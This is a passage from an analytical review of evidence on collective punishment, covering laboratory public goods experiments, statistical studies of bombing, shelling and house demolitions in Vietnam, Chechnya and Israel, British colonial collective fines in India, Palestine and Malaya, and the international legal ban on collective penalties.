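After Chapkovski's experiment, more than half of the students rated the collective fine as unfair. Students who thought their rule fairer also contributed more. This fits his explanation that resentment weakened cooperation, but the students rated the rules after playing, so some may have called a rule unfair because their group had done badly under it. Players whom the computer caught under the collective fine tended to comply in the next round, at least for a while, perhaps because they were ashamed of what they had cost their partners. Those caught under the individual fine then contributed less.

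His enforcer was a computer, which people are unlikely to resent much. Chapkovski describes an unpublished experiment in which the political scientist Eric Dickson used a human enforcer instead. One randomly chosen member of each group of five could punish the other four together. When the enforcer earned more if the others contributed more, collective punishment raised contributions slightly and briefly. When the enforcer's interests were opposed to theirs, it lowered contributions. Withholding contributions from a self-interested enforcer is about the closest a public goods game comes to the revolt that Heckathorn predicted.

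Punishment between members can also reduce their earnings. Over all 50 rounds of the experiment by Duell and colleagues, players who could punish each other after the fact, relying on reports that were wrong 40% of the time, earned about 33.5 tokens a round, while players who could not punish earned 40. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing lost money for both the individual and the group. Players who could punish each other contributed more, and so made themselves poorer. The experiment shows that people will press each other into conduct that benefits none of them, but it does not test hyper-compliance under a collective sanction, because no outside authority fined the groups.

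These experiments last an hour or two, and reactions may change as people get to know each other. Doering and Ody-Brasier (2021), in *Time and Punishment*, followed 1,425 members of 88 savings groups in Colombia for about a year. The groups fined individuals who missed meetings, and the researchers recorded how much each member then paid into a shared emergency fund. Early in their membership, people paid in less after a fine. Later they paid in more, and so did members who had received emergency help from the group. Doering and Ody-Brasier argue that people respond better to a fine once they depend on those who impose it. The members who most resented the fines may have left before the later meetings, though the researchers tested several other explanations and found that none fully accounted for the change.

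If this also holds for collective fines, which the Colombian groups did not use, then laboratory experiments with strangers will exaggerate the resentment. They might also understate loyalty, because people who depend on each other have more reason to protect an offender.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Schild and his colleagues studied support for collective punishment by asking Danes whether the government should tighten restrictions on everyone if some citizens broke the rules. Support was higher among people who followed the rules themselves, and also among those who scored high on a measure of malevolent personality traits. Chapkovski notes that people's readiness to punish a group varies with how similar its members seem. In *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, Pereira and van Prooijen (2018) based three experiments on this idea, reasoning that people see group members who seem similar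 as interchangeable.

### What strangers in fixed groups cannot show

The penalties in these games are small. In Chapkovski's experiment, ten tokens were worth 50 cents, so the 7-token fine was worth 35 cents, while the average student received $22. People may follow their feelings about fairness when that costs 35 cents and behave differently when they could lose a job. Larger stakes would give them a stronger reason to control each other, but also to lie, accuse someone else or resist the enforcer.

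The groups also could not hand over an offender or hide one, because either the computer had already identified who broke the rule or the game made lying impossible to detect. These experiments therefore do not measure the probability that a group will turn over an offender, on which the economic case for collective sanctions largely depends.

Nobody could leave a group, refuse a partner or vote a member out. Fatas, Morales and Ubeda did exclude players, but chose them by lot. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on over-exclusion, although Chapkovski's payoffs would create a motive for it. Under the individual fine, the other two players lose nothing by keeping a player who contributes nothing, because his share of the project doesn't reduce theirs. Under the collective fine, if both of them meet the minimum, each loses about 2.3 tokens a round because of him. They would gain by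 voting him out, if that were free and each token still paid half a token to each remaining player. They would also gain by voting out someone who contributes 4 tokens, because his 4 tokens bring each of them only 2.

In Chapkovski's game, players could punish another player only by taking his tokens, and many raised their contributions when others could do this. An experimenter could add a vote to expel a player, let him join a game where nobody checks contributions, and measure how much the other players there lose because of him.

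## Statistical studies of collective punishment in counterinsurgency

In guerrilla wars, unlike in the laboratory groups, the penalty can be the loss of a home or a life, and the members of a group have often known each other since childhood and know who the fighters are. Armies have bombed and shelled villages and knocked down family homes, sometimes in the hope that the residents would restrain the fighters among them or give them up. The effect is hard to measure because commanders choose whom to punish, and they usually choose places where the insurgents are already strong. A simple comparison of punished and unpunished places would therefore make punishment look useless even if it worked. Each of the main studies tries to solve this problem in a different way.

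### Kalyvas's argument

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in a 2006 book that violence against civilians works when an army is selective and usually backfires when it isn't. He calls violence selective if the army targets individuals it suspects, and indiscriminate if it targets people for something they share, such as the village they live in. By this definition, punishing a whole village is always indiscriminate, even if the army chose the village carefully.

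*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains how selective and indiscriminate violence affect villagers' incentives. Selective violence deters because a villager can lower his risk by keeping away from the insurgents. If the army kills 20% of the people who help them and 1% of those who don't, helping adds 19 percentage points to a villager's risk of death. If it shells the village and kills 5% of residents regardless of what they have done, helping adds nothing to that risk. Fighters also tend to be harder to find and kill than other residents. If only 3% of them die in the shelling, a villager is safer with the insurgents than at home, which gives him a reason to join them.

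The warehouse owner's fine doesn't have this defect, because she fines the workers only when goods disappear, and the workers can prevent that. A penalty on a village could work the same way, but only if the residents could stop the insurgents and the army then left them alone. Kocher and colleagues accept that indiscriminate violence may be effective where residents can act together to defeat the local rebels or persuade them to change their tactics, since no villager can do either alone.

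Lyall (2009) notes in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* that insurgents may also provoke the army by attacking from places they don't fully control, so that the reprisals fall on people who might otherwise have sided with the government.

Kalyvas drew his conclusion from a large number of histories of civil wars and admitted that it did not rest on systematic research.

### American bombing in Vietnam

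In the Vietnam War, the United States backed South Vietnam's government against a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong. American aircraft dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of the South, and some of the bombing came with an explicit collective threat. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe a leaflet that showed a flattened village with the words "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this". Another advised people to protect themselves by asking the Viet Cong to leave. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that reprisals would help deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences more severe.

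Deterrence was only one purpose of the bombing, and Kocher and colleagues point out that no direct evidence has emerged of a general policy of terrorizing civilians in the South. The threat was also hard to comply with. Aircrews dropped leaflets from too high to aim them at anything smaller than a district, and people received so many warnings that they could not easily tell whether their own village was a target. The threat relied on villagers having power over the insurgents they knew, but even those who knew exactly which neighbors were Viet Cong had no weapons to force them out.

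Kocher and colleagues studied more than 10,000 hamlets, small clusters of houses, from July to December 1969. American advisers filled in regular questionnaires about each one, and a formula turned their answers into a rating from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full Viet Cong control). Pilots' reports showed where bombs had fallen. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many hamlets had moved at least one step toward government control by December, grouped by whether aircraft had bombed within two kilometers in September.

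| Control in July | Not bombed | Bombed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate government control | 12% | 1% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% |
| Moderate Viet Cong control | 50% | 39% |
| Full Viet Cong control | 49% | 26% |

(The table leaves out hamlets under full government control, which could not move any closer to the government. Only ten of them had bombs nearby.)

In every row, the government did worse in the bombed hamlets, although the difference for contested hamlets could be due to chance. But commanders may have bombed places where they expected to lose ground anyway, so Kocher and colleagues paired bombed hamlets with unbombed ones of similar size, wealth, terrain and earlier control. Bombed contested hamlets were still about 9 percentage points more likely than unbombed ones to be under Viet Cong control by December.

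They also used a hamlet's ratings in July and August to predict the bombing in September, then estimated the effect of that predicted bombing on control in December. The method is sound only if, after accounting for the September rating, the earlier ratings affect December control through the bombing alone. Dell and Querubin doubt this, because a hamlet where the Viet Cong had been strong all summer but quiet in September might well return to them by December even without bombing. One version of the estimate implies that bombing moves a hamlet 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the size of these estimates isn't believable, whatever their direction.

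Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in the military's hamlet security scores. From mid-1969, a computer program combined the answers to 169 questions into a score for each hamlet, and planners used the scores to help allocate air strikes. The program rounded its results, so a hamlet on 4.49 counted as a 4 and a nearly identical hamlet on 4.51 as a 5. Hamlets that just missed the higher grade received more strikes. During a trial in 1969, when officials calculated the scores but did not circulate them, just missing the higher grade made no difference to the number of strikes.

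The average amount of bombing, compared with no strikes, raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, in a sample where 38% had one. It raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Army records and opinion surveys showed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the advisers' questionnaires.

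The guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the Viet Cong probably hadn't moved fighters in from elsewhere. Few residents left, and nearby villages changed little, mostly in the same direction as the bombed ones. Residents joining the guerrillas is close to the opposite of insiders restraining offenders and resembles the revolt in Heckathorn's theory. The figures don't show why they joined. Some wanted revenge, and others may have wanted protection or had lost their livelihoods. The results also come from hamlets that planners bombed because of how a number was rounded. Planners would anyway have bombed places where they had detailed intelligence, so this comparison can't measure the effect of bombing there.

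### Russian shelling in Chechnya

Lyall found the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russian troops were fighting separatist and Islamist insurgents. Between June 2000 and December 2005, artillery at two Russian bases, Shali and Khankala, hit 73 settlements in 159 recorded strikes, killing at least 265 people. Another 74 settlements within range were not hit. The gunners at Shali fired at random times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents, a practice called harassment and interdiction. Lyall attributes most of the fire from Khankala to drunken soldiers and accidents, citing prosecutions and villagers' complaints.

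Because this shelling had so little to do with what the villages had done, Lyall could treat it almost like an experiment. He matched each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, altitude and other features, and in the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps (searches of a sealed-off village) in the previous 90 days. Attacks in the shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 in the 90 days before a strike to 1.50 in the 90 days after. In the matched villages they fell from 2.15 to 2.05. He attributes the difference, about half an attack per strike or 24%, to the shelling.

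He estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, though the number of lives saved could be anywhere from 25 to 120. Even at the upper end, the shelling killed more than twice as many people as it saved, so it reduced deaths only if one counts soldiers alone.

A writer at the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that harassment fire is random and called the paper a useful empirical analysis in search of a theory. Lyall's matching partly answers the first objection. It would remove any bias from gunners who favored larger villages or villages with more attacks, but not from gunners who chose targets using intelligence he couldn't see.

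Lyall's theory is that shelling can turn residents against insurgents. Residents may blame the insurgents for provoking the shelling, realize that the insurgents can't protect them, and press them to stop. He cites villagers who petitioned rebels in Vietnam and Sudan, villages that changed sides together in Algeria, and civil defence groups that kept rebels out in Guatemala, Kenya and Mozambique. These are cases of insiders controlling fighters, but none comes from the war in Chechnya, which he studied. Lyall acknowledges that a full test would need detailed records of who joined the insurgents and where they moved, which don't exist for Chechnya.

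The randomness that makes his estimate credible also weakens the wedge theory, because villagers near Khankala could not prevent soldiers from getting drunk. One village leader said after a strike that the soldiers fired every time they drank, and villagers often petitioned the Russian authorities to stop the firing. They were pressuring the army, and by Kalyvas's reasoning they had little to gain from pressuring the insurgents instead.

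Souleimanov and Siroky, in *Random or Retributive?*, argue that researchers have treated all indiscriminate violence as random, when some of it is retributive. A village might be able to earn safety from an army that burns houses after an ambush, but not from one that shells at random hours. Only retributive violence is a collective sanction in the sense of the economic models. Its effect is hard to measure because it follows attacks, and so is hard to separate from the effects of whatever caused them. Punishment unconnected with attacks is easy to study but isn't the same policy.

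### Why fewer attacks don't prove mutual control

The number of attacks near a village depends on how many fighters are there, how often each can act and how many targets they have. Suppose a village has ten fighters who each carry out 0.2 attacks in three months, for a total of two. The total falls to 1.4 if their families persuade three of them to stay at home, but also if shells kill three, if three leave for another part of the country, or if the army sends 30% fewer patrols past the village. Lyall found a drop of about this size, and any of these causes could have produced it.

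Other evidence can help to separate them. The table lists what else each explanation predicts and what Lyall's study contains on the point.

| Explanation | What else should happen | Evidence from Chechnya |
|---|---|---|
| Residents restrain the fighters | Appeals to the insurgents, tips to the army, village militias | Recorded appeals went to the Russians |
| Residents flee | The population falls | The population figures date from before the shelling |
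| Fighters attack elsewhere | Attacks rise in other places | No rise within five kilometers |
| Fighters can't move safely | Other people avoid the same ground | Unexploded shells made forests so dangerous that aid agencies brought in firewood |
| Soldiers stay away | Fewer Russian operations after a strike | Lyall matched villages on sweeps before a strike |

Harassment fire was meant to hamper insurgents' movement, and it may have done so by making it unsafe for them to move. This explanation doesn't require anyone's loyalties to have changed.

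Flight is the hardest to assess. Lyall says that massive shelling in a Vietnamese province cut off the Viet Cong's support by driving people into government camps. Residents who leave neither restrain the fighters nor join them. *When Exit is an Option* examines the attitudes of Syrian refugees who lost their homes to barrel bombs. If families with sons are the most likely to leave, a village could lose many potential fighters without anyone having monitored them.

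Lyall checked whether attacks had moved elsewhere. He compared villages within five kilometers of a shelled village with those near an unshelled one and found no significant difference. He also found that insurgents were most likely to strike back in the first two weeks and less likely after that, so a 90-day window seemed long enough. Souleimanov and Siroky accept that both random and retributive violence reduced insurgent activity locally and in the short term, but they are not persuaded that the tactic is effective and argue that timing and location need closer study. A man who left a shelled village to fight thirty kilometers away, or who took revenge a year later, would not appear in Lyall's comparison. However, Lyall notes that most Chechen rebels fought in small groups based in their own villages and that joint raids across districts were rare.

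Kocher and colleagues have a more basic objection to counting attacks. A village may have no attacks either because insurgents fully control it and have nobody left to fight, or because they can't enter it. Kocher and colleagues think their own measure, control, is more suitable, and that the difference in measures may explain why their result differs from Lyall's. But Dell and Querubin also counted attacks and found that bombing increased them, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

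They also suggest that Chechen villagers could influence the local rebels more easily. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and strong support from outside the village, so residents who opposed the local squad also faced the larger organization behind it. If this is right, collective punishment can work only on groups that have some influence over their offenders. The length of exposure may matter too. Lyall measured the three months around each strike, while Dell and Querubin measured bombing that accumulated until the Americans withdrew. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next security score and brought more bombing. Punishment that residents can't avoid may frighten them for a few months but turn them against the army over several years.

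Counts of rebel groups can mislead in the other direction. After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall cites a historian's finding that existing bands had split in half because large groups had become too dangerous, so the increase need not mean that more people had joined.

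### Israeli house demolitions

A family has a much stronger hold over its members than a village has over a guerrilla squad. A suicide attacker cannot be punished after the attack, so the Israeli army has tried to deter attacks by demolishing the homes of attackers' families, a policy that goes back to British emergency regulations of 1945. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) studied demolitions during the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005, and distinguished punitive from precautionary ones. In a punitive demolition, the army destroyed the home of a suicide attacker or of someone suspected of, detained for or convicted of violence. In a precautionary demolition, it destroyed a house because of its location, for instance to clear ground from which gunmen were firing, regardless of what the residents had done.

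Benmelech and colleagues counted 628 punitive demolitions over the whole period and 1,172 precautionary ones in 2004 and 2005, and linked them to the home districts of 150 suicide attackers. They compared each district with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all districts in the same year. Critics who argue that demolitions backfire have instead pointed to differences between districts, since those with the most demolitions also produced the most attackers. Within a district, one additional punitive demolition reduced the number of suicide attackers in the following month by about 6%, and a typical increase of two demolitions reduced it by 11.7%. A typical increase in precautionary demolitions raised the number by 48.7%, and curfews raised it too.

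Benmelech and colleagues describe punitive demolitions as selective violence, because the army aims them at known offenders. But the average house had six or seven residents, most of whom nobody had accused of anything, and the attacker himself was often dead. The army was punishing the residents for a relative's offence, so this was a collective sanction, though on a much smaller group than a village. The contrast between the two kinds of demolition fits Kalyvas's argument better than the label "selective" suggests. A family that might lose its home because of a son's actions has a reason to stop him. Demolishing a house because it overlooks a road gives the family no such reason and is more likely to anger them.

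The evidence on precautionary demolitions is weaker than the size of the effect implies. All but 25 took place in the Gaza Strip, and more than half in one town, Rafah, where the army was clearing a strip of land along the Egyptian border in 2004. Other fighting there at the time could have caused part of the rise in attackers.

The effect of punitive demolitions is also small in absolute terms. An average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month, and one more demolition would have reduced that number by about 0.009. At that rate the army would have to destroy over a hundred homes, with more than 700 residents, to prevent one attack. The number would be lower in the most violent places, perhaps 35 homes in Nablus, which produced 30 of the attackers. These rough figures assume that the effect is the same everywhere. They also leave out shootings and other attacks. Benmelech and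 colleagues had no data on those by district and concede that demolitions might increase them.

Punitive demolitions could reduce attacks through mutual monitoring, if relatives stop a recruit or report him. He might also give up the plan himself out of concern for his parents, as Chapkovski suggested a would-be offender might. The army's other operations might also explain a fall in attacks, because soldiers need good intelligence and control of the area to demolish a particular house, and with these they can also arrest people. Benmelech and colleagues used irregular delays in the authorization of demolitions to check that other operations didn't explain the result. But they could not include arrests, because the figures were not broken down by district, and Frisch thinks preventive arrests did much to reduce the attacks.

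The timing and location of the effect raise doubts about family monitoring. The effect was strongest after one month and almost disappeared within six. Demolitions in other districts of the same region had no significant effect. But the policy applied everywhere at all times, so a family in Hebron had as much reason to watch its sons after a demolition in Jenin as after one nearby. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers and those who send them may be short-sighted. If families are too, a nearby demolition may remind them of the threat for a few weeks. But a brief local effect would also appear if a raid had disrupted the local cell, which usually operated in the attacker's own district.

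The best evidence of families acting as monitors is anecdotal. Israeli officials have often cited relatives who contacted the army and helped it stop an attack to keep their homes safe. The theory predicts this, since parents may notice a change in their son before any intelligence service does. Unlike the battalion at Fort Brown, they could inform in time to save lives, including their son's. But a son whose mother reported him and a son who lost his nerve look the same in the data, because in both cases no attack happened. The Israeli government has admitted that nobody can know how many potential attackers the policy has deterred.

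### Whether civilians inform

Information from civilians would measure insider control more directly than attacks do. Shaver and Shapiro (2017) ask whether civilians decide what to tell each side based on how it behaves, and in particular whether civilian deaths change the flow of information. They note that American officials justified stricter rules on the use of force in Afghanistan in 2009 partly by the fear of losing civilians' cooperation. They also cite Condra and Shapiro (2012), who found that insurgent violence in Iraq rose after the American-led coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did.

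One interpretation is that Iraqis withheld information from whichever side had hurt them. Shaver and Shapiro call this evidence indirect, and it has the same weakness as Lyall's, because Condra and Shapiro also measured violence rather than informing. The pattern is also not fully settled, since Dell and Querubin summarize a 2010 paper by Condra and others in which civilian deaths caused by government and allied forces led to more insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq.

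If the Iraqi pattern holds, punishing a village may fail to make it talk. Coalition troops killed most of these civilians without meaning to, and a deliberate reprisal would presumably cause more resentment. An army could test this by recording the date and village of each tip and comparing punished villages with similar unpunished ones. It would also have to record which tips proved true, since frightened people may name whomever the soldiers already suspect.

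## Archival evidence from British colonial policing

Under laws spanning ninety years, British colonial officials in India, Palestine and Malaya often used threats to demand information from whole villages, and sometimes recorded what they received. Their statutes, reports and parliamentary answers show what officials told people to do and, in a few cases, how people responded, but they cannot be used to measure an effect, as the studies of Vietnam and Chechnya tried to do.

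### Punitive police and tribal responsibility in India

The *Police Act 1861*, reproduced by the Government of Telangana, let officials in India quarter extra police in a disturbed or dangerous area at the inhabitants' expense. A magistrate divided the bill according to what he thought each person could afford, and the government could exempt anyone. The charge for these "punitive police" was a collective sanction, but unlike a fine, it also paid for detection. Residents could end it only by convincing the government that the area was calm, so handing over one robber might not be enough.

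Under the Frontier Crimes Regulation of 1901, the British dealt with Pashtun tribes and villages on the frontier with Afghanistan more than with individuals. The preamble, in *Full Text of Frontier Crimes Regulation (FCR)* (2011), gives the regulation's purpose as suppressing crime "in certain frontier districts". The official in charge of a district could fine a village if he had good reason to believe that its people had connived at a crime, harbored the offender, suppressed evidence or failed to help find him. If somebody died by violence on village land, the regulation presumed that the village was at fault unless the headmen could show that the villagers had had no chance to prevent the crime or had done all they reasonably could to bring the offender to justice. If a whole tribe acted in a hostile way, officials could seize any of its members wherever they found them, confiscate their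 property and bar the tribe from British territory.

The village rule is close to what the economic models recommend. A village could escape the fine by giving up the offender, and it had a defence if it could not have helped, so innocent villages had less reason to revolt. But the official who wanted the fine also judged the defence, and the ordinary courts could not review his decision. The rule for hostile tribes had no such defence. The police might seize a trader in a market town who had never met the raiders. Detaining him could work only as hostage-taking does, if his relatives put pressure on the men responsible.

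The text of the regulation doesn't show how often villages surrendered anyone. The British kept it until they left in 1947, so they presumably found it useful, but a cheap way to punish people would have been useful to them whether or not it reduced crime. The army's reasons for punishing villages had little to do with information. *From Law and Order to Pacification* (Hughes, 2010) quotes an 1896 manual by Colonel Callwell on methods used on the frontier and elsewhere. Callwell recommended destroying villages and carrying off livestock, because people the army did not cow would "rise again".

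Lord Stansgate, a former Secretary of State for India, came to the opposite conclusion. In a parliamentary debate on collective punishment in Kenya (Hansard, 1952), he recalled hearing that 200,000 passive resisters were lying down in Bombay, and said force could not beat that kind of resistance.

### Collective fines in Palestine

Britain governed Palestine between the world wars and supported Jewish immigration, which Palestinian Arabs opposed. Its laws there followed the Indian pattern. According to Palquest's *Criminal Law in Mandate Palestine*, a police ordinance of 1921 let the government declare an area "disturbed or dangerous", charge the inhabitants for extra police and fine them to compensate people for injury or damage. An ordinance of 1924 gave tribal leaders powers of arrest and investigation, and made tribes that did not cooperate liable to fines, detention and the loss of their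 livestock.

The Collective Punishments Ordinance of 1926 at first covered only villages and tribal areas that the government had publicly listed. The government extended it to towns in 1928 and to practically the whole country in September 1929, during a wave of violence. A member of Parliament complained that officials were applying it retrospectively at Safad (Hansard, 1930). If so, the penalty came too late to deter the violence there.

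In 1935 the government removed the need to prove that a crime had taken place in the area it was punishing. The law therefore no longer required Miceli's condition, that the offender certainly belong to the group. *Charles Tegart and the Arab Revolt in Palestine* (2015) reports that the British wrecked about 30 homes in one village, demolishing two, and then found that the suspect came from another.

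Palestinians began a general revolt in April 1936. That summer the High Court struck down a £2,000 fine on Gaza for attacks on an aerodrome, along with 18 similar fines. Auckland Star's *Martial Law?* (1936) reported the official argument that nothing else worked because the authorities could seldom find the saboteur. The army later complained in its own report, Qatar Digital Library's *Military Lessons of the Arab Rebellion in Palestine 1936* (1938), that rulings like this one had given the rebels a weapon. The fines soon resumed. After a road mine killed an officer outside Nablus on 10 August, the authorities fined the town £5,000. At the end of September, London authorized emergency regulations that nobody could challenge in court.

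The fines were very large relative to villagers' incomes. Hughes cites an estimate that a rural family lived on 25 to 30 Palestine pounds (£P) a year. The authorities fined the village of al-Tira £P2,000, the yearly income of 67 to 80 such families, and the villagers took what they could carry and left.

Many villages paid much less than the authorities demanded. In Qatar Digital Library's report, the army admits that officials often failed to collect fines in full, or spread them over so many instalments that villagers hardly felt them. When villages openly refused to pay, troops had to seize property, but the rules protected horses, cattle and grain, so a village could often give up only old furniture. Punitive police posts had little more effect than a fine, because the police in them were Arabs who did little against their compatriots, so villagers paid for detection they did not get.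 The army recommended collecting fines immediately, in cash or perhaps in weapons, and jailing people who refused. It also thought fines should be painful but within people's means, which is hard to reconcile with the sums the authorities were demanding.

Punishment became harsher later in the revolt. In February 1938, after rebels killed an air force officer near the village of Ijzim, troops had orders to confiscate 2,300 goats and 200 sheep from people in the area. A tracker dog led soldiers to two houses whose owners were away, and the army ordered both demolished. Hughes says the dogs gave the method a "spurious exactitude". On another occasion, a dog following a robber's scent led the police to an old blind man and barked at him.

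The army sometimes painted large circles on a house and left it standing, to demolish later if it decided that the village needed further punishment. Bahjat Abu Gharbiyah, a Palestinian rebel, described these marks in his memoirs and wrote that even a cut telephone wire near the village could lead to demolition. The threat was better designed to deter than a fine after the event, because the residents still had the house and knew they could lose it, but it could work only if they were able to stop people from cutting the wire.

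Villagers in Mandatory Palestine were often unable to prevent rebel sabotage or report it safely. Near Shafa 'Amr, rebels blocked the road with trenches, and residents said the rebels had forced them to dig. The authorities fined them £P700 anyway and made them repair the road. The rebels also fined villages that did not support them, in one case £P10 to £P100 per household, or between four months' and four years' income. If a household would lose £P10 to the British for staying silent about an act of sabotage and £P20 to the rebels for informing, it will stay silent. The British could raise their penalty to £P30, but the rebels could then raise theirs to £P40, and the rebels would be more likely to find out which household had talked.

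Some Palestinians did inform. During searches, soldiers made the men of a village walk past hidden Arab informers, who nodded when they saw a suspect. These informers may have wanted money or had a feud to settle, so their help isn't evidence that the fines worked.

Soldiers also treated the villagers' supposed knowledge as proof of guilt. The army reasoned that rebels who laid a mine warned the nearby villages, so those villages were responsible for it. In September 1938, after a mine killed four soldiers near al-Bassa, troops burned the village, herded at least twenty villagers onto a bus and forced it over a mine the soldiers had buried. At Halhul in May 1939, soldiers kept villagers in cages in the heat for days, with too little water, because they wanted to know where the villagers had hidden weapons. About fifteen elderly men died.

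The revolt peaked in 1938, two years after the heavy fines began, and ended in 1939. Anderson (2021) argues in *When Palestinians Became Human Shields* that Britain could defeat it only through harsh collective punishment. Hughes attributes much of the victory to reinforcements, which began to arrive in strength in October 1938 and made extensive repression possible. The reinforcements coincided with the harshest punishments, so it is hard to say what either would have done alone.

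### Templer's questionnaire at Tanjong Malim

In Malaya, Communist guerrillas in the jungle relied on villagers, many of them ethnic Chinese, for food and information. The colonial government declared an emergency in 1948 and gave itself wide powers over movement, food and detention. It used these powers against a whole community in November 1951, soon after guerrillas killed the High Commissioner, Henry Gurney, near Tras. According to BiblioAsia's *The Case of Tras New Village and the Assasination of Henry Gurney*, the government moved 2,160 men, women and children from Tras to a detention camp more than 240 kilometers away.

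His successor, General Sir Gerald Templer, faced a similar case within weeks of taking over. On 25 March 1952 about forty guerrillas ambushed a party on its way to repair the water pipeline near Tanjong Malim and killed twelve people. According to Hansard, Lord Salisbury, speaking for the government, listed ten earlier ambushes in the neighborhood that year and said that people had given effective information only three times in six months. Two days after the ambush, Templer told some 350 headmen and heads of families that they were too cowardly to give the information they had, and that "many of you are not innocent".

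Templer confined people to their houses for 22 hours a day, which stopped most of them from working. He also closed the schools and cut the adult rice ration from about six and two-thirds pounds a week to four. Then he sent every household a questionnaire asking who the local Communists were, which shops supplied them, and who collected their money and carried their messages. Nobody had to sign it. According to Time magazine, soldiers collected the answers in sealed boxes, which Templer opened himself.

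Some of the questionnaires contained only insults. A few days later the authorities arrested 28 people in Tanjong Malim and a neighboring village. According to Hansard, the Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, said that some of the arrests resulted from the questionnaires. Templer lifted the daytime curfew after 13 days and restored the rice ration. At the end of April, Lyttelton said only that the government had received useful information and that it was too soon to assess the full results.

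This is the clearest case in the colonial records of a threatened group giving up names, though the threat may not have been the reason. Woodrow Wyatt, a member of Parliament, had pointed out in Hansard that guerrillas murdered informers and the police could not protect them. If they killed one informer in twenty, a villager who talked openly would accept a 5% chance of death to end a curfew for everyone. The questionnaire removed most of that risk, because every household received one and the guerrillas could not tell which had answered. Templer couldn't tell either, so silent households suffered no more than helpful ones. He might have received the same names from an anonymous questionnaire without a curfew, but he didn't try that first. Anonymous writers can also denounce a rival or a creditor, and the number of arrests doesn't show how many of those arrested had helped the guerrillas.

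Lord Listowel, who had questioned the government in the Lords, predicted that people would keep quiet as long as they feared the guerrillas more than the British, who could not match the guerrillas' brutality. He said he had known men who went into detention camps innocent and came out Communists. In the state of Pahang, he said, people had given information after the police protected them properly. Salisbury replied that the 680 men in the area were enough for people to cooperate if they wished to. Lord Milverton, a former district officer for Tanjong Malim, called the measures just but said only that he hoped they would be effective.

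The government was also inconsistent about what the measures were for. Lyttelton told the Commons that the object of cutting the rice ration was to keep food from the guerrillas and was "not punitive". Salisbury agreed about the rice but admitted that the curfew and school closures contained "an element of punishment". In December, asked about collective reprisals in Malaya, Lyttelton said, according to Hansard, that the policy had nothing to do with military matters and was meant entirely to bring witnesses forward or to punish people who stayed silent. Because the government had given several aims, it could call the policy a success if it achieved any of them.

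### Why the records can't settle whether it worked

There was no comparison group for Tanjong Malim, such as similar towns that Templer left alone after an ambush or asked for information without punishing. A fall in attacks near the town would prove little about the effect of the punishment, because guerrilla attacks fell across Malaya, from 123 a week in February 1952 to 30 in October, according to Hansard.

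Historians still disagree about Templer's part in that wider decline. *Debating the Malayan Emergency* describes how revisionists, led by Karl Hack and Donald MacKay, have criticized the older accounts of the campaign. Ramakrishna (2001), in *'Transmogrifying' Malaya*, replies that such critics overlook the confidence Templer gave the government and the public. If Ramakrishna is right, Templer's forceful manner may have mattered even where punishing a village achieved nothing.

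The officials who ordered the punishments also judged the results. The army's report on Palestine describes a large sweep in which troops rounded up the men of several villages and made them watch mortar fire or bombing, to show what might happen to their homes. The report admits that the audience showed "far less awe than delight" and that many rebels had probably hidden until the troops went past. It still credits the operation with keeping the area quiet for the rest of the revolt. That may be true, but the rebels could equally have gone elsewhere, and the officers had an interest in believing that the operation had worked.

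Official accounts also leave out much of what soldiers did. After rebels killed two British soldiers in Jerusalem in November 1937, troops searched Silwan, the village the authorities blamed. The authorities then made it pay for a post of twenty police. General Wavell, the commander in Palestine, praised the troops' restraint and noted that one suspect had died falling over a cliff. Hughes found an officer's diary saying that the soldiers beat twelve Arabs to death with rifle butts. Anyone who relied on Wavell's account would misjudge both the severity of the punishment and the reason for any silence or obedience that followed.

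The government detained 62 villagers at Permatang Tinggi in Malaya in August 1952. By the following February, it had freed 37 of them and deported 21 to China (Hansard, 1953). The early releases suggest that officials had little evidence against most of the detainees, but the figures do not show whether any of the 62 had useful information.

### The ban on collective penalties

By the time of Tanjong Malim, international law already forbade some collective penalties. In April 1952 a War Office minister told the Commons (Hansard) that the British army followed the Hague Rules, an earlier code of war. Those rules forbid an occupying army to punish a population for acts of individuals for which it "cannot be regarded as collectively responsible". A commander could still argue that the population was responsible, much as Templer did when he told his audience that many of them were not innocent.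 The minister added that reprisals against a community might be allowed in certain circumstances.

Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, adopted in 1949 but not yet ratified by Britain, rules out that argument. *International law and Israel*, from City St George's, quotes the article's rule that no protected person may be "punished for an offence he or she has not ...". The article also bans collective penalties, measures of intimidation, and reprisals against protected people and their property. Under Article 33, a villager's silence cannot make him answerable for an ambush, although a court could still try him for a crime of his own, such as supplying the guerrillas.

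The article protects civilians in the hands of a foreign power during a war or an occupation. It is much harder to apply to a government putting down a revolt in its own territory, which is how Britain classified the Palestinian revolt. In 1977 a further treaty, the second Additional Protocol, extended the ban to civil wars, but only for states that accepted it. Serralvo (2022), in *Concomitant Prohibitions*, notes that the law of war now bans every kind of collective punishment, yet no treaty clearly defines the term. An official can therefore still say, as Lyttelton said of the rice ration, that a measure that makes a whole town suffer is only for security.

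Some colonial legal powers stayed in force after British rule ended. Israel kept the 1945 regulations that are the legal basis for its punitive house demolitions, and argued after 1967 that the regulations still applied in the West Bank and Gaza.

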